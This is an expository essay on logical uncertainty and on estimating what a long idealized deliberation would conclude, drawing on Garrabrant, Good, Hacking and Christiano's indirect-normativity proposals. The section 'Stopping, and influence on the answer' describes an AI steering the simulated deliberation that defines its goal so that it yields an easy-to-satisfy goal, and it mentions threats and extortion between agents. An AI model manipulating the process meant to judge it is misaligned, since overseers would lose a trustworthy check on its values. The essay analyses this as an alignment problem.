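# Estimating what a deliberation would conclude before running it

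## Reflection as a computation, and uncertainty about its result

A reflection process is a specified deliberation, by people or by a program, whose final answer somebody has agreed to treat as authoritative about what to value or do. For example, a panel of twelve might spend a thousand years studying whether humanity should ever settle other star systems. Fixed rules determine who replaces a member who dies, which library the panel may read and how it votes, and they require a yes or no answer on the last day. The output of the process is the answer the panel would give if it finished. Several proposals define an agent's goals as whatever a long deliberation would conclude. An agent with such a goal cannot wait a thousand years, and the panel may never meet, so the agent has to act on an estimate of the output.

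It is odd to estimate the output, because under a certain idealization arithmetic determines it. Let *x* be a complete description of the panel on its first morning (the members, the library, and the rules). Let *F* be the function that takes the panel's state on one day to its state on the next. The output is the verdict in the state reached by applying *F* about 365,000 times, starting from *x*. *F* and *x* therefore determine the answer in the same sense that the definition of pi determines its millionth digit.

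The idealization rests on several assumptions. Nobody can write down a function that reproduces how twelve real people respond to an argument, so *F* has to be a program that stands in for them. The panel must be sealed, because if it reads the news or runs an experiment, its verdict depends on facts about the world that *x* leaves out. If the rules leave anything to chance, such as breaking a tie by lot, *x* must include a list of random numbers. Where any of these assumptions fails, uncertainty about the verdict is partly ordinary ignorance about the world. Calculating the verdict also doesn't give it authority. A panel with a slightly different library might return the opposite verdict, and somebody still has to decide which panel counts.

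### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two reasons you might not know what a computer will output even though you know its program. The input may depend on a coin toss you did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, which you have not worked out. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because somebody has to look at the coin to resolve it. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, because known definitions already settle the answer and more thinking alone could find it. Uncertainty about what the idealized panel would conclude is also logical.

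People often face such uncertainty and handle it easily. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often. The support for 1/10 comes from the digits already known, and *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* describes the evidence for equal frequencies in pi as overwhelming. The estimate looks sensible, but the standard theory of probability rules it out.

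### Why the axioms leave no room for the doubt

Suppose that A implies B. B can be true in two mutually exclusive ways, with A or without it, so

Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(B and not A).

Because A implies B, "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the first term equals Pr(A). The second term cannot be negative, so Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Whatever follows from a claim is therefore at least as probable as the claim.

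Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", the example that Garrabrant and colleagues use. If B is true, it is provable in arithmetic, and anything provable in arithmetic follows from every claim, including A. A reasoner who is certain of A must therefore be certain of B. If B is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the reasoner must give B probability 0. The reasoner can't give B a probability of 1/10 in either case.

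The panel raises the same problem. A day-by-day record of its thousand years, with each day following from the last by *F*, is a proof of its verdict, although a very long one. A reasoner who obeyed the axioms would therefore put probability 1 on the correct verdict before the first meeting. This ideal, called logical omniscience, is certainty about every logical consequence of what one already believes. Bayes' theorem does not relax it, because the theorem describes how to update probabilities on new information, and a proof gives a logically omniscient reasoner none.

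The usual defence of the axioms is a betting argument: someone whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. For digits of pi the argument asks too much. If you sell for ten cents a ticket that pays a dollar when the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has already computed a 7 will take ninety cents from you with certainty. The only defence is to compute everything the bookmaker can. (Logical inductors, a later construction, weaken the demand by admitting only bookmakers with efficient strategies.)

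### Good, Savage and Hacking

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. He thought 1/10 was the natural probability, at least for betting, but admitted that his own theory forced him to reject it because one of his axioms gave logically equivalent propositions the same probability. He suggested a weaker axiom, under which the probabilities have to agree only if you have *seen* that the propositions are equivalent. A set of beliefs could then stop being reasonable once somebody found a proof.

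Good insisted that the question had practical uses, and one of his examples resembles the panel's case. People who need the limit of a convergent sequence often stop when the last three terms are close together and assume that the limit is near. They are estimating the result of an endless computation from its recent behaviour, which can mislead. In the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., the thousandth term adds only a millionth, but the total is still about a thousandth short of its limit, roughly a thousand times the size of that last step. A panel whose opinion has hardly shifted in a century may likewise be much further from where its opinion would settle than its recent changes suggest.

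*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) presents a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking proposed suspending the rule Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction, but, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle what number to assign before the proof arrives, which is the panel's entire problem. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2019) restates Savage's challenge as how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn from mere thinking or computing. It proposes using the rate at which a person's probabilities are incoherent as a guide, instead of demanding perfect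 coherence.

### Approximations that come good too late

One could keep the omniscient ideal as a target and approach it gradually. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) examined this idea in *Inductive Coherence* for computations that require too much computing power to run. They call an assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a formal theory coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute such an assignment for a theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic, but a program can approximate one by producing, for each sentence φ, a sequence of numbers M₁(φ), M₂(φ), M₃(φ), … that converges to φ's probability in that assignment.

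Convergence constrains only the limit of a program's estimates, not the estimates before it. Let φ be "the panel answers yes", and suppose that the true answer is no. A program could report an arbitrary 0.97 until it had simulated all thousand years, and then report 0 from then on. Its estimates would converge, but they would be useless, because the first sensible one would come after the run that the estimate was meant to replace. In 2012, Abram Demski required the *n*th approximation to be certain of every theorem with a proof of length *n* or less. This requirement does not help if the shortest proof of the verdict is about as long as the deliberation, because the program can still report any probability until the end.

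*Inductive Coherence* addresses this by requiring the approximations to respect patterns among sentences. Take a program *f* that, for each input *n*, returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. One can see without running *f* that the claims "*f*(*n*) = 0" and "*f*(*n*) = 1" exclude each other. A good approximation should therefore give them probabilities that sum to at most 1, even before it can compute *f*(*n*). More exactly, suppose an efficient program can write out three lists of sentences, and for every *n* the formal theory can prove that exactly one of the three *n*th sentences is true, though it may not be able to prove which. The probabilities that the *n*th approximation gives those three sentences must approach a sum of 1 as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can list an endless series of theorems, the probability that the *n*th approximation gives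 the *n*th theorem also approaches 1, even when the proofs grow far too fast for anyone to find them in time.

This is real progress on the relations between claims, but it falls well short of an estimate for the panel. The guarantee applies to infinite lists, in the limit, and the panel is a single item. It bounds how far along the sequence of approximations a pattern appears, but computing that approximation may take exponential time or worse, so the estimate might require more computation than the deliberation. It also does little to constrain the individual probabilities. For digits of pi that cannot be computed efficiently, it makes the sum of the ten probabilities approach 1 but does not determine how to divide the total among them. Assigning 1/10 to each requires some further principle.

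### Calibration and squared error

When the truth is already yes or no, an estimate of 0.8 is usually considered good if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about a fraction *p* of the claims they give probability *p* turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration among the things to ask of a reasoner under logical uncertainty, remarking that someone whose 30 per cent claims come true 80 per cent of the time is not very reliable. The definition compares probabilities with outcomes and does not involve chance, so it applies to digits and panels as well as to coins.

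Calibration alone is a weak test, and squared error makes up for part of the weakness. Score each forecast by (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, and average over the forecasts; lower is better. Suppose that ten panels have finished their work. Of the first five, four answered yes. Of the last five, one did. Three people had made forecasts beforehand:

| Forecaster | First five panels | Last five panels | Calibrated? | Mean squared error |
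| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 0.80 | 0.20 | yes | 0.16 |
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | 0.25 |
| Lena | 0.95 | 0.05 | no | 0.1825 |

Eight of Ruth's forecasts missed by 0.2, adding 0.04 each to her total, and two missed by 0.8, adding 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 per forecast. Omar is perfectly calibrated, since five of his ten "50 per cent" panels answered yes, but his forecasts give no information about which five. Lena is overconfident but scores better than Omar because she sorted the panels as well as Ruth did. Of her score, 0.0225 (0.15 squared) comes from being off by 0.15 in every group. The other 0.16, the same as Ruth's, comes from not knowing which panels in each group would be the exceptions.

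The score also rewards honest reporting. If your actual probability is *q* and you announce *p*, your expected squared error is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

All of this needs at least ten panels, and really many more. If the panels behaved like independent draws and 0.8 were exactly the right figure, a set of five would produce exactly four yeses only about 41 per cent of the time, so Ruth's record is partly luck. For the one panel that the agent cares about, there is no frequency to check. The forecast's squared error will be either (1 − *p*)² or *p*², and with hindsight the best forecast is always 0 or 1. If nobody runs the panel, the forecast can't be scored at all.

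The analogy with pi fails here because nobody has a record of finished thousand-year panels. The estimate of 1/10 for a remote digit is supported by the many digits people have already computed, which provide feedback in the form of true outputs from earlier, similar computations. Forecasters can test themselves on shorter panels or easier questions instead, but then the claim to calibration assumes that the long panel resembles them, and a deliberation is presumably worth running for a thousand years only if it can reach conclusions that a short one would miss. A good overall record is also limited evidence, since a forecaster who has predicted ninety-nine small panels and one major one can be badly wrong about the major one with little effect on their average score.

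Running part of a reflection gives an agent evidence about the panel in question, but more computation does not always bring an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose you want to know whether a number of about a hundred digits is prime, and, unknown to you, it is the product of two fifty-digit primes. By the rule that Yuan mentions for large numbers, about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so 0.4 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate. Finding no prime factor below 100 should raise the estimate to about 3.6 per cent, and finding none below a million should raise it to nearly 11 per cent. Each figure is calibrated, since roughly that share of the numbers that pass the same tests are prime. The testing reduces the average squared error across all numbers of that size, but for this number each round moves the estimate further from the truth.

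Any method for estimating what a reflection process would conclude therefore raises two questions. Is the estimate calibrated before the run, and what record could we use to check that? Does the estimate improve steadily during the run, or only on average across the ways the run could have gone?

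## Christiano's proposals to act on a deliberation nobody runs

The thousand-year panel simplifies a goal for powerful AI systems that Paul Christiano wrote down in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what to value, instead of listing the values. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, his goal was the first precisely specified one that was "not terrible", meaning that a system could pursue it without caveats and not obviously cause terrible consequences. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

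The deliberator is a mathematical model of one human brain in a virtual environment. It has powerful computers, a terminal to write on and centuries or more to think. At the end it writes a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible outcome is. The AI's goal is to maximize that score. Formally, the goal is code that would return the score if run for a very long time, but nobody has to run it.

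Someone still has to build the brain model by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or have the AI infer it from observations. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that each simplification in the model amounts to a hidden ethical decision. For example, people reason worse when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer hunger may be part of why people care about each other.

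### Maximizing a function you cannot compute

The same essay compares Christiano's definition to "let *n* be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but infeasible to compute. The comparison is a good one, partly because people know a lot about this *n*. By the prime number theorem, about one in 8.8 × 10^29 of the numbers in that range is prime, which gives an estimate of *n* that is off by less than one part in 10^29. But nobody has a usable way to tell whether *n* is odd or even, so the best available probability for either is about 1/2. An agent whose goal depended on the rough size of *n* could therefore act with confidence, while one whose goal depended on its parity would be guessing. Nobody has proved whether the outcome of a long deliberation is more like the size of *n* or its parity in this respect.

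Christiano hoped that an AI could learn about the hypothetical person from real people. People can reason about what such a person would conclude, so an AI at least as capable should be able to as well, perhaps by watching people or asking them. He had doubts about this approach because it assumes that the deliberation works for the reasons people think it does, and that the AI can connect its observations of the world to an abstract mathematical definition.

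In *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital from his AI control blog, Christiano proposed judging actions instead of worlds. He began with *U*(*w*), how good he would judge a possible world *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection, and replaced it with *U′*(*a*), how good he would judge an *action* *a* to be after the same process. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected *U′*(*a*), averaging over what the reflection might conclude. Worlds are enormous, and a person might have to change a great deal to evaluate one, whereas actions are more familiar. The reflection does have to foresee the consequences of each action, but Christiano thought it needed only to be as wise as the agent. If the reflection would approve of an action for reasons the agent can't anticipate, the agent can't use that approval to choose.

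The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that predicting a long deliberation was worth exploring, but noted that exact predictions may be infeasible and that it is hard to define a valid approximate prediction without specifying the goal in some other way. For example, two utility functions might agree about 99.9 per cent of outcomes but disagree about the one the agent would bring about. Whether they are close depends on which outcomes matter, and the deliberation was supposed to settle that.

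Christiano replied that he also assumed exact prediction was infeasible. His agent would maximize the expected value of *U*(*a*) under its uncertainty about *U*, rather than predict a utility function and then follow it. This answers the objection as stated, because averaging over possible verdicts requires no measure of how similar two verdicts are. However, how well the agent acts then depends entirely on the probabilities it assigns.

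Kosoy pressed that point with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. If a program can efficiently generate example questions with answers that are right on average, a learner can train on them until its estimates are about as good as any efficient method's. For an arbitrary function that takes a lot of computation, the best efficient estimator may need stored hints that take as much computation to produce as the function itself. Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an agent to pursue such an abstractly defined goal. He also warned that the best efficient estimator need not be accurate. Like Omar, who said 50 per cent about every panel, it might be calibrated but uninformative. Christiano said he was sceptical of the approach and would treat it as a fallback if methods with more direct feedback failed.

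### How coarse the estimate may be

Some decisions need very little information about the output. Suppose action A is worth 10 if the panel would answer yes and 0 if it would answer no. Action B, which keeps the question open, is worth 6 either way. If the probability of yes is *p*, A is worth 10*p* on average, so the agent only needs to know whether *p* is above 0.6. If it is, the agent should choose A. In the table below, "true frequency" is the fraction of panels that answer yes among those that get the estimate in the first column.

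| Estimate | True frequency | Choice | Average result | Best possible choice | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.59 | A | 5.9 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | A | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The estimate of 0.10 is badly wrong but doesn't reduce the agent's payoff. An agent that estimates 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.5 chooses A expecting 7 and gets 5, when it could have had 6 by choosing differently.

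Lena, the overconfident forecaster from the earlier table, loses nothing here either. She and Ruth would both choose A for the first five panels, where it averages 8, and B for the last five, averaging 7 overall. Omar, with his forecast of 0.5, would choose B every time and get 6. But if B were worth 9, Lena would still choose A for the first five panels because of her 0.95 forecast, and would get 8 there instead of 9.

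An agent that doesn't know which choices it will face needs estimates that are good for all of them. Suppose B's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the agent says *p* when the true frequency is *q*. It chooses wrongly only when B's value lies between 10*q* and 10*p*. Averaging the loss over all possible values of B gives 5(*p* − *q*)², which is 0.2 when *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5. This justifies the scoring rule's penalty on the squared gap between estimate and frequency, because that gap is proportional to the average loss from miscalibration across a spread of decisions.

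The agent can use the same numbers to decide when running the deliberation is worthwhile. With a correct *p* of 0.7 and B worth 6, it gets an average of 7 by choosing A immediately. If it could learn the verdict first, it would get 10 with probability 0.7 and 6 with probability 0.3, an average of 8.8, so it should give up to 1.8 to learn the verdict. One reader of the 2012 proposal worried that an AI might consume the universe to compute the answer. An agent that reasons correctly would count the resources it used up against the value of A and B, which limits the danger. But if these units stand for the whole long-run future, a gain of 1.8 could still justify a very large computation.

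Choosing among many actions creates a further problem, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose that ten actions are each worth 5, and that each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The probability that at least one estimate is too high is 1,023/1,024, so the agent almost always picks an action that it rates at 7 but that is worth 5.

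The standard remedy is to discount high estimates. In this example every action rated at 7 is worth 5, so an agent that knew its own record would report 5. The curse disappears if each estimate is the correct average given everything the agent knows, including how the other actions scored. This is more demanding than calibration over all actions, because the estimates must be calibrated among the highest-rated actions. When an AI searches through millions of plans, the highest-rated ones will probably be unusual, and it may have no record of how well it estimates plans like those.

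*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the related worry that the simulated thinker might settle on a utility function that only approximates the right one, and that strongly optimizing the approximation could produce a very different outcome from optimizing the right one. Better estimates of the deliberation's output would not help, since an agent that knew the output exactly would still optimize the approximation.

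### Considered judgment as a fixed point

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a process made up of deliberations that each last only a few days. A person can carry out some of them to provide feedback, which is missing for a thousand-year panel.

Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte each. Let *J* be any function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer. A person has a few days to answer a question *Q*. They can write programs, run experiments, talk to friends and call *J* on as many other questions as they like. Christiano writes *R*ᴶ(*Q*) for the answer they end up with. Because the person can call *J* freely, *R*ᴶ should in some sense be at least as good as *J*. If *J* and *R*ᴶ are the same, *J* reflects the person's considered judgment, because a few more days of thought using *J* would not change any of the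 answers. Such a *J* is a fixed point of the map from *J* to *R*ᴶ.

Chess shows why a fixed point can contain far more thinking than anyone does in a few days. To decide whether White wins from a position, the person lists White's moves and asks *J* about each resulting position. If *J* is right about those positions, *R*ᴶ is right about the original one. The person can answer checkmate positions directly. So if the person takes care to exclude endless games, a *J* that agrees with *R*ᴶ everywhere must be right about every chess position.

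The essay treats long computations, such as the panel's deliberation, in the same way. When the person is asked what the panel will conclude from its state on a given day, they apply *F* once and ask *J* about the next day's state. On the last day they read the verdict. If each state fits in a gigabyte, *J* can agree with *R*ᴶ on every day only if it gives the true verdict from the start.

A fixed point always exists if *J* may answer at random. When *J* is asked "Will *J* answer no to this question?", either definite answer makes the other one correct, so neither is stable. But if *J* says yes with probability *p*, a person who consults it and reports the truth says yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two agree at *p* = 1/2. Christiano's general argument uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which a continuous map from a solid ball or cube to itself maps at least one point to itself.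 The possible probability distributions over *J*'s answers form a set of that general kind.

There may also be many fixed points, which matters more for estimation. If the person answers a hard question by repeating *J*'s output, every value of *p* is stable. Christiano warns that someone exploring chess without noticing that games can loop might assign any value to a looping position. In such cases the definition doesn't determine a single output to estimate. The answer is unique if every chain of questions ends in questions the person can answer unaided.

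Christiano also considered a malicious fixed point, an answer V that causes anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. He thought such an extreme case was unlikely, because the person can answer some questions directly and would not answer those with V. He expected that people could scrutinize their reasoning closely enough to catch milder versions. If they could not, he would restrict the scheme to questions whose chains end. He compared the issue to computing with unreliable parts, where each correction has to remove more errors than it introduces.

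Training *J* to match the person's answers can make it more or less accurate, depending on how accurate it is at the start. Suppose that the person asks *J* three rewordings of a yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer, but reports the opposite by mistake 2 per cent of the time. If *J* is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each rewording, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time and the person's report 4.7 per cent. If *J* then learns to match the person and they repeat the process, the error rate settles near 2.1 per cent. If *J* starts out wrong 60 per cent of the time, the error rate settles near 97.9 per cent. Both end points are stable. If the person misreports the majority more than one time in six, the error rate moves towards 50 per cent wherever it starts. Real errors would be harder to remove, since a predictor that misunderstands a question will probably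 misunderstand its rewordings too.

### Checking one answer in a hundred

To build *J*, Christiano assumes a very powerful program, Predict, which takes a sequence of observations and predicts the next one. The machine keeps a log of questions, each followed by its answer. To compute *J*(*Q*), it uses Predict to predict what would come next in the log if *Q* were added.

The machine usually makes only that one prediction, but in 1 per cent of cases it also generates a random training question. The person spends a few days answering it with *J*'s help, and the machine adds the question and their answer to the log. If Predict were perfect, *J* would equal *R*ᴶ, because *R*ᴶ's answer always follows a question in the log. At two days per check, a million uses would need about 10,000 checks, or 55 years of one person's time. Christiano thought similar tricks could reduce the workload further.

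This version fails if the predictor is imperfect. Almost every random file is meaningless, so Predict could get 99.999 per cent of the training questions right and still be wrong about every question that makes sense. The person might also answer differently than they normally would, because somebody who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method has good reason to suspect that something odd is going on.

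Christiano's repair is to have Predict supply the training questions. The machine now puts a marker before each log entry: 0 if a question and its answer follow, and 1 if only a question follows. A check has four steps:

1. The machine computes *J*'s answer to the question somebody actually asked.
2. It adds a 1 to a copy of the log and has Predict produce the question likely to come next.
3. The person answers that question, consulting *J* as before.
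4. With probability 1/2, the machine logs a 0, the training question and the person's answer. Otherwise it logs a 1 and a question picked at random from all those that *J* had to answer during this check.

The entries marked 1 teach Predict which questions *J* receives, including the ones people ask while working on other questions. If Predict learns this well, its training questions have the same distribution as the questions it answers in use.

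That fixes the problem of meaningless questions, but the log will probably lack answers to rare ones. A million uses add about 5,000 answered questions to the log. If one question in a million is about whether to settle other star systems, there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of those 5,000 will be.

A subtler weakness is that *J* can match the panel's logged answers and still get the verdict wrong. Suppose that the true verdict is no, but *J* answers yes with probability 0.97 for every day. On every day but the last, the person asks *J* about the next day and copies its answer, so 97 per cent of the logged answers are yes and *J* is perfectly calibrated against the log. Only a question about the last day can reveal the error, and 5,000 answered questions spread evenly over the panel's 365,000 days would have only about a 1.4 per cent chance of including one. A predictor that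 modelled how *F* works might do better without that feedback, but the log alone wouldn't show whether it had. Christiano assumed a predictor strong enough to avoid such failures and acknowledged that a more realistic one would require many new ideas.

### Stopping, and influence on the answer

The 2012 proposal also needs a stopping point. In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano suggested letting the deliberation run until one could expect it to have converged adequately. Kosoy had suggested inferring a utility function from how people behave now. Christiano objected that a real committee may not yet have reached a sensible compromise, and added that letting it deliberate requires only predictions of what its members would do, not a theory of how their minds work.

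Convergence would make estimation easier too. If a panel's opinion settles in the same place despite small disturbances, an agent could predict that place from broad facts about the panel, without following the deliberation day by day. But in the same exchange Christiano mentioned that people may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which evolve in a path-dependent way. Two such deliberations could each converge and still disagree because they began differently, and running them longer would not fix this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal replaces "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", a question about which nobody has reliable intuitions. "Until it converges" is a reasonable answer only if someone can recognize convergence, which is difficult even in deliberations small enough to solve exactly.

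Readers who discussed the 2012 proposal when it appeared raised the possibility that the AI could influence the simulated person's deliberation, which determines the number the AI is trying to maximize. If that person reasons about the AI, or runs a copy of it, their conclusion depends on how the AI behaves. The AI might then behave in whatever way leads them to write down a goal that is easy to satisfy.

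In the example of A and B, suppose that the panel can work out which action the agent will take and tends to endorse whatever has been done in its name. It will answer yes if the agent takes A and no if the agent takes B. An agent that is certain of yes will take A, and one that is certain of no will take B. Both forecasts turn out to be right and are perfectly calibrated, but the first agent gets 10 and the second gets 6, so the agent has a reason to make yes come true. It can no longer learn anything from the panel's answer about whether A was a good idea.

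One reply was that the AI can't control the deliberation if the simulated people take no input, don't run the AI inside the simulation, and give their result blind. Christiano thought that the deliberators might eventually want to let the AI in, once they were capable enough to do it safely, because that would help them control what it did. On this view, the separation is a precaution that they could later relax. Considered judgment has no such separation, because the person consults the estimator at every step.

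Blackmail is another possible channel of influence. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post omits the details because the forum banned the subject, but much of the discussion below it concerned agents that extract concessions through threats. One commenter replied that the simulated researchers could notice any problem that people outside could, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready. He was more worried that the AI doing the estimating would lose such a bargain first and stop pursuing the deliberation's answer.

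In a newer formulation, Christiano replaced the hypothetical people in virtual rooms with people who reflect while living in the real world under their AI's protection, and who may each delegate to slightly later people. He expected an AI to find these people easier to predict, because any system capable of gaining power has to make similar predictions. One reader objected that the chain might lead to people in a future the AI considers very unlikely, which it has no practice in predicting. Christiano answered that he meant people very similar to those who would actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them abstractly without predicting their individual statements. He was less sure what to do about their incentives. People in one of these possible futures might realize that something in their past had gone wrong and keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a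 different future, in which they would never exist.

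## Small deliberations in which the estimate can be worked out exactly

Invented panels can be simple enough for us to calculate how good an estimate of their verdict is at each stage of their work, which nobody can do for real panels. Suppose a panel weighs 100 considerations about settling other star systems, one at a time. Each counts +1 (for) or −1 (against) with equal probability. A forecaster watches the first *k* steps and then estimates the output. The examples below vary how the panel turns the considerations into an output and whether the considerations are independent.

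The coin-toss models leave out one difficulty, which is that uncertainty about the hundredth consideration of an idealized reflection is logical. Here the forecaster treats it as empirical so that ordinary probability theory applies. The models therefore describe an ideal reasoner, and any problems that appear in them don't come from a lack of computing power.

### Totals and parities

Suppose the output is the sum of the 100 considerations, and they are independent. The remaining considerations are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so the best estimate after *k* steps is the running sum. Its error is the sum of the remaining 100 − *k* considerations. Each has mean 0 and a square of 1, and the product of any two has mean 0 because they are independent. The expected squared error is therefore 100 − *k*, which falls by 1 with each step.

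This improvement is steady, but slow in the units people usually care about. The typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, is 10 at the start, about 7.1 halfway through and 5 after 75 steps, so halving it takes three-quarters of the deliberation.

In another example, the considerations are the same, but the output is yes if the number of +1s is odd and no if it is even. After 99 steps the forecaster knows whether the count so far is odd, but the last consideration is equally likely to change that or leave it the same. The best estimate therefore stays at 0.5 from the start through step 99, with an expected squared error of 0.25, which drops to 0 at step 100.

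Christiano's count of primes showed the same contrast between size and parity. Parity is hard to estimate because any single consideration can reverse it, however lopsided the rest are. The difficulty does not come from having a yes-or-no output. If the panel instead answered yes whenever the sum was positive, the side ahead after 25 steps would win about two times in three, and the side ahead after 75 steps about five times in six.

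The result also does not depend much on the coins being fair. If each consideration were +1 with probability 0.6, the probability that an odd number of the last three came out +1 would be 0.504, so the forecaster would still know almost nothing with three steps left. Even if each consideration were +1 with probability 0.9, the estimate with ten steps left would be within 0.06 of one half.

The parity case also shows why an agent can't always decide how long to deliberate by asking whether the next step alone is worthwhile. In the earlier choice between action A (10 for a yes, 0 for a no) and action B (6 either way), the agent picks B at a probability of 0.5. Knowing the verdict first would raise its average payoff to 8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2 to run all 100 steps. The first 99 steps alone are worth nothing, so an agent that stopped when a step failed to improve its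 estimate would stop immediately.

### Good estimates that get worse

In the independent sum, the first 25 considerations might include 17 for and 8 against. The best estimate of the total is then the running sum, +9. If the remaining 75 include 33 for and 42 against, the total is 0, so the forecaster's estimate was exactly right before the panel met and off by 9 a quarter of the way through.

Nobody made a mistake in this run, and runs like it are not especially rare. The running sum is at least 9 away from 0 after 25 steps in about 11 per cent of runs. The expected error, which is the average over all the ways the deliberation might go, fell from 100 to 75 over those steps, but the realized error in this run rose.

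Realized error often rises even in ordinary runs. In any run that ends at +10, the gap between the ideal forecaster's estimate and the output starts at 10, ends at 0 and changes by exactly 1 at every step. It must therefore shrink at 55 of the 100 steps and grow at the other 45, whatever order the considerations come in.

Among the roughly 8 per cent of runs that end at exactly 0, the *average* squared error also rises, from 0 to about 25 at the halfway point, and then returns to 0. This doesn't contradict the steady fall across all runs, because picking out these runs requires knowing the output. Runs that end far from 0 start with large errors, and the fall in those errors outweighs the rise in the runs that end at 0.

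The uncertainty a forecaster honestly reports can also grow as evidence comes in. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who wins only if he avoids a gaffe until election day. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, he has a 1/8 chance of winning. If he survives the first week the chance rises to 1/4, and if he survives the second it rises to 1/2. The expected squared error of a correct probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so it rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25. Before the first week, though, the forecaster expects the error to fall, because there is an even chance that a gaffe that week will settle the outcome. An outside forecaster would see the same pattern with a panel that endorses a plan only if three separate reviews find no fatal flaw.

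### Considerations that cancel

In all the cases so far, the forecaster had the right probabilities. Suppose instead that the last 50 considerations cancel the first 50 in order, so that the 51st is the opposite of the 1st, and so on. The output is then always 0. A panel might work like this if it spent its first five centuries collecting arguments and the next five finding a reply to each. The forecaster doesn't know about the pairing, assumes the considerations are independent, and reports the running sum.

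During the first half, the running sum behaves like a sum of independent coin flips, so the expected squared error after *k* steps is *k*, reaching 50 at step 50. In the second half, the replies cancel the early considerations one by one, and the error falls to 25 at step 75 and 0 at the end. An agent that had time for only half of this deliberation would have done better to skip it, because the error is also 0 at the start.

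The forecaster claims an expected squared error of 100 − *k*. This is far too pessimistic at the start, when their estimate of 0 is exact, but correct from step 50 onwards. Checking only whether the errors are as large as claimed would therefore reveal nothing wrong in the second half, even though the estimate is too high whenever it is positive and too low whenever it is negative.

A more open-minded forecaster would eventually detect the pairing, but not from the first 50 considerations, which look the same whether or not replies are coming. If the forecaster had given the pairing a 1 per cent chance at the start, seven matching replies in a row would raise that to about 56 per cent by step 57.

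The error can fall steadily even when the forecaster's assumptions are wrong, so a falling error doesn't prove that the forecaster understands the deliberation. If the last 50 considerations repeated the first 50 instead of cancelling them, the running sum's expected squared error would fall throughout, from 200 at the start to 125 at step 25, 50 at step 50 and 0 at the end. A forecaster who knew about the repetition could double the running sum at step 50 and get the exact answer.

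### Why the expected error cannot rise for an ideal reasoner

The estimate that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional expectation: the average of the output over all the possibilities that remain, weighted by their correct probabilities. Conditional expectations obey the rule of iterated expectations, which a probability text from the University of Waterloo lists among their basic properties. Today's estimate equals today's expectation of any later estimate made with more information. At +9 in the independent sum, the next estimate will be +10 or +8 with equal probability, which averages to +9. If a forecaster expected to be at +10 tomorrow on average, they would already have reason to say +10. (Logical inductors, and the estimators that the Alignment Research Center, a research group, hopes to build, work with approximate forms of this rule.)

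The rule leads to an exact account of how fast errors fall. Call the output *Y*, the estimate after *k* steps *E*ₖ, and the estimate at some later step *E*ₘ. The earlier error splits into two parts:

*Y* − *E*ₖ = (*Y* − *E*ₘ) + (*E*ₘ − *E*ₖ).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. By step *m* the forecaster knows how far the estimate has moved, so *E*ₘ − *E*ₖ is a known number. The remaining error, *Y* − *E*ₘ, averages 0 given everything known at that point. The product therefore averages 0 too, which leaves

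average of (*Y* − *E*ₖ)² = average of (*Y* − *E*ₘ)² + average of (*E*ₘ − *E*ₖ)².

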